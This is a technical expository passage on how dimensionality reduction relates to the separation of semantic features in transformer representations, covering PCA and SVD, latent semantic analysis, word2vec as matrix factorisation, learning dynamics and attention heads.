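# Dimensionality reduction and the separation of semantic features in transformer representations

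## Features, codes and dimensionality reduction

Dimensionality reduction replaces long lists of numbers with shorter ones that keep as much as possible of some chosen quantity, usually variance. Statisticians use it to summarise large tables of data, and it also underlies one account of how a language model's internal numbers come to carry meaning. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer represents text as vectors with far fewer coordinates than there are words, contexts or concepts to distinguish. According to this account, training compresses the statistics of language into these few dimensions, and each dimension comes to represent one property of the text, such as being about an animal or being in the past tense. An analyst could then recover these properties by applying dimensionality reduction to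 the trained model's vectors.

A researcher can inspect or alter one property on its own if every property has a separate place in the vectors. Researchers call properties entangled when they share places, so that reading or changing one also reads or changes another.

### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of d numbers for each. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the lookup table as an embedding matrix of size |V| × d, with one row for each token in the vocabulary V, in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. An activation vector is the list of d numbers that represents a token or text at a given layer.

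A token has the same row in the embedding matrix wherever it occurs. Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, contrasts this token embedding with the contextualised embedding, the vector that the layers produce for one occurrence of the token. "Rock" starts with the same vector in a geology textbook and in a concert review, and only the layers can distinguish the two uses.

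They do so by addition. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in, so that after L layers the vector for a token is

h(L) = h(0) + [attention output + feed-forward output], summed over layers 1 to L,

where h(0) is the token embedding (plus, in some models, a vector for the token's position). Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens' vectors, while feed-forward blocks work on each token's vector by itself. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, every layer reads from it through a linear map, and whatever a layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. They put its width at hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

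Rotating the residual stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Individual coordinates of the stream therefore have no special reason to be meaningful, and an analyst has to look for meaning in directions, which may involve all the coordinates. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neurons" for values that have just passed through a non-linear function applied to each coordinate separately, as happens inside the feed-forward blocks. Rotating these values would change what the network computes, so individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful than individual coordinates of the residual stream.

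### Features and their codes

A semantic feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "is an animal" or, for a grammatical property, "past tense". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions of a feature. The first is any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", although it looks like a mixture of two. The second is a property that people understand, which would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding network might rely on but nobody has understood yet. The third, which they use but acknowledge is slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) use a looser definition, which is any concept or relation that researchers try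 to measure or manipulate in a model's representations. This definition is more practical, but it still allows features like "cat plus car", and a method that returns directions is of little use if they represent mixtures of this kind.

The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about the form in which features appear. According to it, an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

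h ≈ c + x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + xₘaₘ

Here c is a constant vector, aᵢ is the direction for feature i, and xᵢ is the strength of that feature in the given text. If gender has such a direction, adding it to the vector for "king" should give a vector near the one for "queen". Only the last step, from strengths to vector, has to be linear. The strengths may depend on the words in very complicated ways, as they likely would for a feature such as sarcasm. Elhage and colleagues split the hypothesis into decomposability, meaning that the vector can be described through features that make sense independently of each other, and linearity, meaning that the features correspond to directions. They expect linearity mainly because a typical layer begins with a linear map, so it can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step.

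The code of a feature is the direction or subspace in which the model represents it. A subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat region through the origin. A yes-or-no feature may need only a line, but the days of the week need a plane if the model arranges them in a circle. The formula allows more features than dimensions (m > d), in which case the directions cannot all be orthogonal, a situation called superposition.

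Researchers do not always mean the same thing by "direction". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a study by Arditi and colleagues on how models refuse requests. That study computed one vector and used it in two ways. It added the vector to activations, where the vector's length matters, and it removed the component of activations along the vector's line, where length is irrelevant. Both uses are legitimate, but the first supports a claim about a vector and the second a claim about a line.

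The scope of the hypothesis is also unsettled. Lee and colleagues adopt Smith's (2024) distinction between a strong version, in which all features are linear, and a weak version, in which some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that the counterexample was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose making the claim about one feature at a time and specifying the model, layer and texts used to test it. Even a feature's name can mislead, since "gender" means the change from "king" to "queen" in one study and bias in sentences about nurses in another.

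### Principal components and singular values

Suppose an analyst has recorded n activation vectors and stacked them as the rows of an n × d matrix H, after subtracting the average vector from each. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the unit vector v along which these rows vary most:

v₁ = the unit vector v that maximises vᵀCv, where C = HᵀH / n

C is the covariance matrix, and vᵀCv is the variance of the data along v. The second component v₂ maximises the same quantity among directions orthogonal to v₁, the third among directions orthogonal to both, and so on. The solutions are the eigenvectors of C:

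Cvₖ = λₖvₖ, with λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d

Each λₖ is the variance along its component. Keeping the first k components preserves a share (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) of the total variance, and no other k directions preserve more.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) applies to any matrix M at all, including a table of how often words occur together:

M = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0

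The first pair of unit vectors maximises uᵀMv, which measures how strongly a pattern across the rows is linked to a pattern across the columns, and σ₁ is that maximum. Each later pair maximises the same quantity among directions orthogonal to the earlier ones. Keeping only the first k terms of the sum gives the rank-k matrix closest to M in summed squared error. PCA is the SVD of the centred matrix H, with the vectors vₖ as the principal components and λₖ = σₖ²/n.

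PCA ranks directions by variance without reference to meaning, so any link between the two is the analyst's assumption. The ranking also depends on how one measures length. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 9 and 1, the first is the leading component and holds 90% of the variance. Multiplying the second coordinate by 4 raises its variance to 16 and makes it the leading component. If the weights that read it are also divided by 4, a network that reads these coordinates only through linear maps still computes the same thing. Yao and colleagues make the general point that PCA needs an inner product (a rule for lengths and angles) to order its directions, whereas computing the difference between the average vectors of two groups of texts does not.

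### Two processes under one name

"Dimensionality reduction" can mean something that training does to the statistics of language, or something that an analyst does to a trained model's vectors.

The simplest example of dimensionality reduction in training is a transformer with no layers, which Elhage and colleagues consider in their 2021 paper. It looks up a token's embedding and multiplies it by a second matrix, the unembedding, to produce a score for every possible next token. The model can learn only which tokens tend to follow which. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a complete table of those tendencies has 2.5 billion entries. If the embedding dimension d is 1,000, the two matrices have 100 million entries between them, and their product has rank at most 1,000. Training must therefore find a low-rank approximation of the table, as truncated SVD does. But training minimises the error of next-token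 predictions, in which frequent pairs weigh more than rare ones, and it need not make its directions orthogonal or put them in order. The layers in a full transformer add a great deal that no table of adjacent pairs contains.

An analyst applies dimensionality reduction to vectors the model has already produced, so it does not change the model. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, the experimenters ran GPT-2 and LLaMa on books published before 1919 and recorded vectors at six points in every block. They used PCA to reduce the LLaMa vectors from 4,096 coordinates to 512, then made two-dimensional plots from the reduced vectors. They did not centre the vectors first, to keep the origin in place, so the method is strictly an SVD of the raw vectors. The resulting directions depend on the books as well as the model, and a corpus of computer code might have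 produced different ones.

The two processes are easy to confuse. Training may well have compressed language into d dimensions, but PCA, applied later with a different criterion, may pick out directions that played no special part in that compression. PCA also returns a full set of orthogonal directions for any data, including random numbers, so finding principal components in a model's vectors is not evidence of how the model stores information.

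### Three senses of "separated"

Researchers who call two features separated, or disentangled, may have any of three properties in mind.

A feature is *readable* if a linear formula, called a linear probe, recovers it from the activation vector h. Formally, Lee and colleagues require that, for a given model, layer and body of text, there are weights W and an offset b such that Wh + b predicts the feature with an average error no greater than a tolerance fixed beforehand. The analyst supplies the probe, so its success does not show that any later layer uses the same information. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes a related distinction between the number of features that a layer stores and the precision with which the next layer can access them.

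A feature *has its own code* if it has a direction or subspace along which no other feature's code has a component. Under the ordinary dot product, this means that the codes are orthogonal. Pointing in different directions is not enough, since almost any two directions differ. Because the condition is about angles, it depends on the choice of inner product, as PCA does.

A feature is *independently changeable* if an intervention on the activation vector can change how the model treats that feature without changing how it treats others. The usual intervention is steering, in which one adds the feature's direction to the vector and observes the output. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes steering as adding a learned bias to the activations while the model runs. Following Park and colleagues, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis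 of Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes independent changeability as causal selectivity: Pr(z | ℓ + αℓₘ) = Pr(z | ℓ). Adding the direction ℓₘ of concept m, scaled by any α, does not change the probability of any other concept z.

An example with two features in two dimensions shows that readability guarantees neither of the other properties. Let "is an animal" have the code a = (1, 0) and "is plural" the code p = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. A word with animal strength x and plural strength y then has the vector h = xa + yp = (x + 0.6y, 0.8y).

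| Word | x | y | Vector h | Dot product of h with a | h₁ − 0.75h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stone | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| stones | 0 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| dogs | 1 | 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |

Both features can be read exactly, since h₁ − 0.75h₂ gives the animal strength and 1.25h₂ gives the plural strength. Yet "is an animal" does not have its own code, because p has a component of 0.6 along a. Measuring how far each vector extends along the animal direction would therefore put "stones" more than halfway to being an animal. The probe avoids this error because its weights, (1, −0.75), are the animal direction minus a correction for plurality. Yao and colleagues stress this difference between a code and a probe. They note that both are lists of d numbers, but that under a change of coordinates h → Ah the code becomes Aa while the probe becomes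 (A⁻¹)ᵀw, and that without an inner product there is no standard way to turn one into the other.

Whether the animal feature can be changed independently depends on how later layers use the vector, which the table doesn't show and which doesn't affect the probe's accuracy. If later layers compute plurality with the corrected formula 1.25h₂, adding a to "stone" turns it into an animal and leaves plurality at zero, while adding the probe's weights lowers plurality by about 0.94. If they instead use the dot product with p, adding a raises the plural score by 0.6, while adding the probe's weights leaves it unchanged. If they computed both features from the same dot product, no added vector could change one without the other.

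Even when two features have orthogonal directions, a later layer may combine them into one judgement. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, therefore measure independent change by its effects further downstream. *Selectivity* compares a steered feature's effect on its own concept with its effects on other concepts. *Independence* compares the effect on a concept from its own feature with the effects on it from other concepts' features. They add *disjointness*, which holds when the effect of steering two features together equals the sum of the effects of steering each alone. Disjoint features are not necessarily separate. If the plural score is the dot product with p, a push along a adds 0.6, a push along p adds 1, and both together add 1.6. This satisfies disjointness, but the push along a still changes the plural score.

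### The account as four premises

With these terms in place, the dimensionality-reduction account comes down to four premises:

1. Training compresses the statistics of language into the model's limited number of dimensions.
2. The dimensions that it keeps correspond to semantic factors, that is, to the properties that make words and contexts behave differently.
3. Each factor therefore has a code of its own.
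4. PCA, or a similar method, recovers those codes from the activation vectors.

The compression premise is the easiest to make precise. One can count the co-occurrences in a training text, factorise the resulting table, and compare the factors with the vectors a network learned from the same text. It would count against the premise if the learned vectors bore no resemblance to the leading factors, or if they carried much information that no co-occurrence table contains, such as the answer to a sum worked out mid-sentence.

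The idea that the kept dimensions are semantic rests on distributional semantics, which Grindrod summarises as the working hypothesis that words similar in meaning have similar distributions across a large body of text. If this is right, whatever best summarises distributions should also summarise meanings. Evidence against this would include leading dimensions that followed word frequency, position in the text or a few unusually long vectors, and dimensions that mattered for prediction but matched no property anyone could state. Finding a label for a dimension is not enough to show that it is semantic, because a person shown the ten highest-scoring words on almost any dimension can think of one. The label must also predict scores on words that its inventor has not seen.

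The argument depends mostly on the "therefore" in the third premise, but that inference is not logically valid. In the example of stones and dogs, the model keeps two dimensions that span exactly the plane of the two semantic factors, yet the codes are about 53 degrees apart and neither factor has a direction to itself. For each factor to have its own code, something else has to keep the factors apart, either a pressure in training or a fact about how the factors are distributed in text. Measured overlap between the codes of distinct features, or a count of features larger than the number of dimensions, would be direct evidence against the premise. If steering one feature also changes another, that is weaker evidence, since the mixing may happen in later layers.

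Testing recovery requires codes that are already known independently, either because an experimenter planted them in artificial data or because labelled examples have determined them. PCA fails the test if its components are blends of the known codes. That failure would not refute the other premises, and a different method might succeed on the same vectors. The main candidate is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each activation vector from a few directions in a large learned set. The phrase "or a similar method" therefore makes the claim hard to refute unless the method, model, layer, feature and texts are named in advance. Otherwise a defender can answer every failure by switching to another method, much as a defender of the weak linear hypothesis can exclude any feature that turns out not to be linear.

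## How training compresses word statistics into semantic dimensions

The first two premises, that training compresses the statistics of language and that the dimensions it keeps are semantic, have the most evidence. Some of that evidence is older than neural language models. By 1990, information retrieval researchers had factorised tables of word counts and found that related words ended up close together.

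### Latent semantic analysis

A search engine that matches words will miss many relevant documents, because people rarely describe the same thing in the same words. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990), in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, cite a finding that two people choose the same main keyword for a well-known object less than 20% of the time. To address this problem, they built a table of counts, with a row for each word and a column for each document, and kept only the leading 100 or so factors of its SVD. This gives every word and document a position in a space of about 100 dimensions. The system places a query at the average position of its words and returns the documents whose directions are closest to the query's.

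They demonstrated the method on the titles of nine technical memos, five about human-computer interaction and four about graph theory. For the query "human computer interaction", word matching finds three of the five relevant titles. The other two have no indexed word in common with the query. One of them is "The EPS user interface management system", which the SVD places near the query because "interface" occurs alongside "human" and "computer" in another title. In two dimensions, all five relevant titles lie close to the query and the four on graph theory do not. (They picked the titles so that two dimensions would be enough.)

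This success supports a weaker claim than the second premise: it is evidence that the space as a whole is semantic, but it leaves open whether any single axis is. Deerwester and colleagues called the factors "artificial concepts", but they did not try to interpret them or rotate them to a meaningful orientation. They didn't need to, because retrieval depends only on lengths and angles, which don't change when the axes are rotated.

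Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, used the same method as a theory of how people learn vocabulary. Their columns were passages of text. They replaced each count by its logarithm and gave less weight to words that occur evenly across passages, since such words do little to distinguish one passage from another. They then tested the resulting vectors on multiple-choice synonym questions. Scores were best with about 300 dimensions and far lower with only a few dimensions or with no reduction, so compressing the vectors to a moderate size made them better at representing meaning.

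They use an example of three houses to explain why the number of dimensions matters. Someone on a hill estimates that house A is 5 units from B and 5 from C, and that B and C are 8 units apart. These distances fit on a flat map. But if all three houses stand on one straight road, the two shorter distances must add up to the longest, so the estimates contain errors, and a reasonable correction is 4.5, 4.5 and 9. When the right number of dimensions is known, the estimates can be used to correct one another. If the road were curved, fitting the houses to a straight line would make the estimates worse, which is why using too few dimensions does harm.

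Word counts contain errors of the same kind. "Overweight" and "corpulent" are near-synonyms, but a writer usually picks one of them, so they seldom occur in the same passage and look unrelated in the raw table. But they share neighbours, and words with the same neighbours have to lie close together in a space with few dimensions. Landauer and Dumais attribute most of what their model learned to such indirect links.

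The dimensions depend on the corpus. Deerwester and colleagues noted that placing new documents in an existing space gives a different result from including them in the original analysis. This dependence counts against the idea that English has one set of semantic dimensions, but it is consistent with the compression premise, which is about whatever text a model was trained on.

### Word2vec as factorisation

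Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, is a small neural network that learns word vectors without building a table. It reads through a text and adjusts the vectors so that words occurring near each other have a high dot product and randomly paired words a low one. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that this procedure nevertheless has a table as its target. If the vectors had enough dimensions, and leaving aside some weighting constants, the best possible dot products would be

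wᵢ · w′ⱼ = log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j together, and w and w′ are a word's vectors as a centre word and as a neighbour. The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is zero if they co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive if they co-occur more often.

In practice word2vec has a few hundred dimensions for many thousands of words, so it cannot match the PMI table exactly. The 2014 result does not determine which approximation it learns. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* that it is not the truncated SVD of the table. The logarithm in PMI goes to minus infinity for pairs that almost never co-occur, and SVD, which minimises squared error, uses most of its capacity to fit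 those pairs.

They replaced word2vec's loss with a polynomial approximation that is accurate when the vectors are short. The target then becomes

M*ᵢⱼ = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

This is also zero for words that co-occur at chance level, but it always stays between −2 and 2. If word pairs are suitably weighted and each word has the same vector in both its roles, training minimises ‖WWᵀ − M*‖², where W has one row per word. This is dimensionality reduction in the strict sense, because the solution is the d leading eigenvectors of M*, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, up to a rotation of the whole space.

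To check the approximation, they trained 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words on two billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested them on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?"

| How the vectors were made | Analogies completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Training on the approximate loss | 65.1% |
| Direct factorisation of M* | 66.3% |
| Direct factorisation of PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
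| Direct factorisation of PMI | 8.4% |

For word vectors, this is about the strongest evidence one could expect for the compression premise. Vectors computed from co-occurrence counts alone are nearly as good as those word2vec learns, and the main directions of the two sets match closely. But the last row shows that two tables built from the same counts can give vectors of completely different quality, so saying that training compresses the statistics of language has little content unless one specifies the statistic.

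The leading dimensions are also semantic, in that they correspond to topics. The words closest to word2vec's first principal component are personal names such as "jones" and "scott". Those closest to the second are about government, and those closest to the third are about geography. These dimensions reflect the corpus, since biography, government and geography are common subjects of Wikipedia articles. Later components are harder to interpret. The words closest to the hundredth include "northern", "worker", "laid" and "oak".

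By contrast, the grammatical distinction between verb forms has no principal component of its own, even in a model whose solution is known exactly. Karkada and colleagues took pairs such as "went" and "going" and computed the difference between the two vectors in each pair. The average difference gave a direction that combined a few leading components, many of them related to history or change over time, and the individual differences scattered noisily around it. As training adds components, it first captures more of this shared difference and later adds mostly noise.

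### Why broad distinctions come first

The order in which a network learns its dimensions also bears on whether they are semantic. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied a network that receives an item's name, such as "canary", and predicts its properties, such as "can fly". The network has one hidden layer and no non-linear functions, so it only multiplies its input by two matrices, which makes its learning simple enough to solve on paper.

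The solution depends on the SVD of the table that links items to properties. Suppose the weights start out very small, learning is slow, and the inputs for different items do not overlap. Each singular factor then grows separately from the others, and its strength a follows an S-shaped curve up to the singular value s:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the strength at the start and τ sets the unit of time. If a₀ equals a small number ε, the factor is almost fully learned after

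t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

Stronger factors are therefore learned sooner, with learning time roughly inversely proportional to a factor's strength, s. This happens because each layer can only improve at a rate proportional to what the other layer already passes on. Both layers start near zero, so growth is exponential at a rate set by s, and a small advantage compounds. In a network with a single layer of weights, the learning time is τ ln(s/ε), which is nearly the same for every factor.

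Broad categories tend to have large singular values because many items and many properties vary together along them. Saxe and colleagues generated artificial species by letting properties mutate down the branches of a family tree. The singular vectors followed the branches, with the largest singular values at the earliest splits, so the network learned to tell animals from plants before birds from fish. Partway through training on a smaller example, the network predicted that salmon can fly, because it had learned that salmon are animals and that some animals fly, but not yet how birds differ from fish.

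The same theory implies that a network can miss a real category altogether. For a category of K_o items and K_f properties hidden among N_o items and N_f properties, learning requires

SNR × K_oK_f / √(N_oN_f) > 1

where SNR measures how much more often the category's properties occur inside it than outside. Take 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties scores about 1.26, so the network can learn it. One with 30 of each scores 0.71 and is lost in the noise, even if it would make perfect sense to a person. The factors that survive compression are the statistically strong ones, and these are only sometimes the ones an analyst cares about.

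Word2vec appears to learn in much the same way. In the approximate version that Karkada and colleagues solved, the variance along component k rises to its eigenvalue λₖ in a time of (1/λₖ) ln(λₖ/sₖ²), where sₖ² is the initial variance. Ordinary word2vec showed similar steps in their experiments, although its components mixed slightly during training.

### A table of four words

With a small table, we can do the whole calculation by hand. Each column is a contrast between two kinds of context. A word scores 1 if it occurs in the first kind, −1 if in the second, and 0 if the contrast does not apply to it.

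| Word | Animal / plant | Mammal / fish | Flower / tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| shark | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| tulip | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| oak | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Every column sums to zero, so the table is centred. The columns are also orthogonal. For example, multiplying the first two entry by entry gives 1, −1, 0 and 0, which sum to zero. So if M is the table, MᵀM is diagonal, with diagonal entries 4, 2 and 2, and the singular values are their square roots, 2, √2 and √2.

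The first singular direction separates animals from plants and accounts for half of the table's total variance. It has a strength of 2, which no other direction shares, so the SVD determines it completely apart from its sign. A network would also learn it first. With ε = 0.01, the formula of Saxe and colleagues gives a learning time of about 2.6τ for animal/plant and 3.5τ for each finer distinction.

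The other two singular values are equal, and here the SVD has no unique answer. Mammal/fish and flower/tree are one valid pair of directions, but so is any other orthogonal pair in the same plane. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0, 1, 1)/√2 and (0, 1, −1)/√2, and the words then have these scores:

| Word | Animal / plant | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| shark | 1 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
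| tulip | −1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| oak | −1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

Mixture A groups dogs with tulips and sharks with oaks. No one would name that grouping as a property, but it is as good a singular direction as the one that separates mammals from fish.

A network trained on this table still keeps the two features separate. In its word vectors, the difference between "dog" and "shark" is orthogonal to the difference between "tulip" and "oak", whichever axes the analyst chooses. The codes are orthogonal only because the columns of the table are. Each feature has its own code, as the third premise requires, but SVD fails to recover the features, so the fourth premise is false here. Exact ties between singular values are rare in real text, but if two values are close, a small change in the counts can rotate the axes by a large angle.

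### From word pairs to next-token prediction

Language models learn to predict the next token from all the tokens before it, rather than to match pairs of words. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends the factorisation argument to this task.

The analysis begins with a table that has a row for each word in the vocabulary and a column for each distinct context in the training text. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 if it never does. This table, the support matrix S, ignores how often a word follows a context, so a continuation seen once counts as much as one seen a thousand times. Subtracting each column's average gives the centred support matrix S̃. For example, if 4 words out of a vocabulary of 10 can follow a context, those 4 get the value 0.6 in its column and the other 6 get −0.4. Centring loses no information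 needed for prediction, because adding the same number to every word's score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

The model's scores are a product WH, where W has a row for each word and H now has a column for each context. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus a very small penalty on the size of both matrices. To give a word zero probability after some context, the model has to lower that word's score without limit relative to the words that do occur there, while the score differences among the words that do occur stay finite. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the unlimited differences become far larger than the finite ones. After rescaling, the scores depend only on which words can follow which contexts, so the theory uses the support matrix rather than the probabilities.

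Many pairs of matrices W and H have the same product. The penalty favours the pair with the smallest total squared size, which splits each singular value equally between the two:

W = UΣ^(1/2)R and H = RᵀΣ^(1/2)Vᵀ

Here UΣVᵀ is the SVD of the limiting scores, and R is a rotation that the theory leaves undetermined. The last step replaces the limiting scores with S̃. This substitution is proven only for certain symmetric cases and is otherwise supported by experiments. If it holds, words that can follow the same contexts get similar vectors, and each singular factor of S̃ has its own direction in the model, orthogonal to the others.

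To derive the timing result, Zhao and Thrampoulidis have to replace the prediction error with the squared difference ‖S̃ − WH‖². The problem is then equivalent to training the two-layer network of Saxe and colleagues, with contexts as the items and next words as their properties. If the weights start very small, factor k appears abruptly at a time Tₖ proportional to 1/σₖ, so the factors with the largest singular values again appear first.

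They tested this on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", with subjects such as "dog", "trout" and "tulip". A two-layer transformer with 128-dimensional vectors could separate animals from plants after 20 passes through the data. It learned finer groups, such as organisms that live in water or reproduce with pollen, between passes 40 and 200. The first singular direction of S̃ separated animals from plants, as expected. The second combined a contrast between mammals and other animals with a contrast between two plant attributes, growing roots and reproducing by pollen. Mixture A in the four-word table similarly combines a distinction among animals with one among plants.

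### Single dimensions and sign patterns

For natural text, they used TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and WikiText-2, which comes from Wikipedia. They reduced these collections to 1,000 words and 10,000 frequent contexts of two to six tokens each, computed S̃ for both collections, and looked at the words that scored highest on each singular direction. Most single directions had no evident meaning.

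Combinations of directions did better than single ones. Zhao and Thrampoulidis grouped words that had the same pattern of positive and negative scores on the first five to seven directions. The groups included past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names in TinyStories, and months, numbers and units in WikiText. The patterns also had a hierarchy. In TinyStories, positive scores on the first two directions picked out verbs, the sign of the third separated past from present tense, and the fifth separated out the forms ending in "-ing".

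The four-word table shows how this can happen. Mixture A has no meaning by itself, but its sign and the sign of animal/plant together identify every group. When animal/plant is positive, a positive mixture A means mammal and a negative one means fish. When animal/plant is negative, a positive mixture A means flower and a negative one means tree. A space can therefore be perfectly semantic even if some of its directions can't be interpreted on their own.

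The sign patterns warrant caution. Five directions give 32 possible patterns and seven give 128, but only some were coherent, and the researchers judged coherence by whether a list of typical words looked meaningful. They did not check whether the labels predict where other words fall. When they grouped the words with k-means, a standard clustering method, they again found past-tense verbs, proper names and numbers. K-means uses only the distances between points, so rotating the axes would not change its result. This suggests that the meaning is in the leading subspace and that the particular axes SVD returns contribute little.

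In GPT-2, an older language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, sign patterns over the leading directions also gave interpretable groups, with richer semantics than in the small collections. S̃ required too much computation at that scale, so the experimenters factorised GPT-2's own output matrix instead. The result is therefore evidence that GPT-2's word vectors have semantic structure, but it does not test whether that structure comes from the support matrix.

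### How far the derivation reaches

The proof assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary. This is awkward for an account based on compression, because a model with that many dimensions can keep every factor. GPT-2's smallest version has 768 dimensions for its 50,000 tokens. Zhao and Thrampoulidis conjecture that a model with d dimensions keeps the d strongest factors, and this held in a small synthetic test with three dimensions and squared error. The compression premise is therefore still a plausible conjecture for next-token prediction, although it has been proved for the approximate version of word2vec.

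The timing result assumes squared error, which language models do not use. With their ordinary loss, the singular values grow without limit instead of levelling off, but in simulations the largest ones still grew first. Real transformers also show some evidence of an early start. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks the unembedding matrices of the Pythia models, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints from throughout training. The ten leading directions moved most between steps 128 and 512 and then settled, apart from an anomaly in one model around step 116,000. This fits a theory in which dominant factors form first, but it does not identify what the directions represent.

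The most consequential assumption is that training can place each context's vector anywhere. A real transformer computes that vector from the words of the context. The theory leaves those words out, so two contexts get similar vectors only if they share next words. This works for short contexts, which recur with different next words, but most long contexts occur only once in the training text and so have exactly one next word. If every word follows equally many such contexts, all the singular values of S̃ are equal, which extends the tie in the four-word table to every direction, and no semantic dimension stands out.

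*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) investigates what transformers do in this situation. In one of its three artificial languages, each input consists of an identification number, a shade such as "dark red" and a variety of shape such as "small circle", and the correct output is a single label, in this case "red circle". The language has 800 inputs and 8 labels, one for each combination of 2 colours and 4 shapes. The labels contain no information that "red circle" has more in common with "red square" than with "blue star", so the theory of fully trained classifiers predicts that the vectors for different labels will end up equally far apart.

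After 30 passes through the data, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar vectors in the largest transformer, although nothing in the labels favoured this. By 10,000 passes, this semantic structure had weakened, and the vectors were closer to the equal spacing that the theory predicts. The change was clearest in larger models and strongest near the output, while earlier layers could retain some of the semantic structure.

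Semantic structure arose here without any shared next words, so the centred support matrix cannot be its only source. Some of it must come from the inputs and the way a transformer processes them. The structure was also temporary, so training does not always preserve the semantic dimensions it produces. This may matter less for large language models, which are typically trained on most of their text only a few times and so may never reach the late stage.

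A theory that takes the inputs into account is available for a simpler case. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider a linear network and data with two yes-or-no features, say shape and colour. They ask whether shape has the same direction in every context. One can subtract the average vector for red circles from that for red squares, do the same for blue ones, and take the cosine α of the angle between the two differences. A value of 1 means that shape has a single direction regardless of colour. At the end of training,

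α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ is a ratio measured in the inputs and ν_y the same ratio measured in the targets. It compares the strength of the interaction between shape and colour with the strength of shape by itself. If both ratios are ¼, α is 0.6, and the two shape directions are 53 degrees apart. If either is zero, α is 1.

Applied loosely to language, this would mean that "plural" gets one consistent direction to the extent that being plural changes text the same way for animals as for plants. Real networks are less simple, because alignment improves with depth but is weaker after a non-linear function than before it. Yang and colleagues found signs of this weakening in Gemma 4, an open language model, where removing non-linearities also helped linear probes generalise.

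Their result does not establish that different features get separate codes, because a feature can have the same direction in every context and still overlap with another feature's direction. The exact solution assumes that the shape and colour components of the data are already orthogonal, as the columns of the four-word table are.

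## Attention heads as projections onto smaller subspaces

Everything a model learns has to fit into the d dimensions of its residual stream. Attention heads impose a stricter limit, set before training, because each head reads tokens through matrices that keep only a small fraction of those dimensions. If a head kept only the features relevant to its task, the architecture would help separate semantic features, which compression alone does not guarantee.

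### What a head computes

An attention head copies information from some tokens' vectors into others'. Three of its matrices turn a token's vector h, which has d coordinates, into shorter vectors with m coordinates:

query q = W_Q h, key k = W_K h, value v = W_V h

To update token i, the head compares that token's query with the key of each token j it can draw on, which in GPT-style models means token i itself and the tokens before it. The score is sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √m. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total, which gives positive weights αᵢⱼ that sum to 1. A head "attends" to token j when this weight is large. An output matrix W_O then maps the weighted average of the values back to d coordinates, and the model adds the result to the residual stream:

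hᵢ → hᵢ + W_O(αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + …)

(This leaves out a normalisation step and, in some models, a rotation that depends on the token's position.)

Grindrod notes that m is usually d/n in a layer with n heads. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and 12 heads per layer, so each head uses 64 dimensions. Its query, key and value matrices each have 64 rows and 768 columns, and its output matrix has 768 rows and 64 columns.

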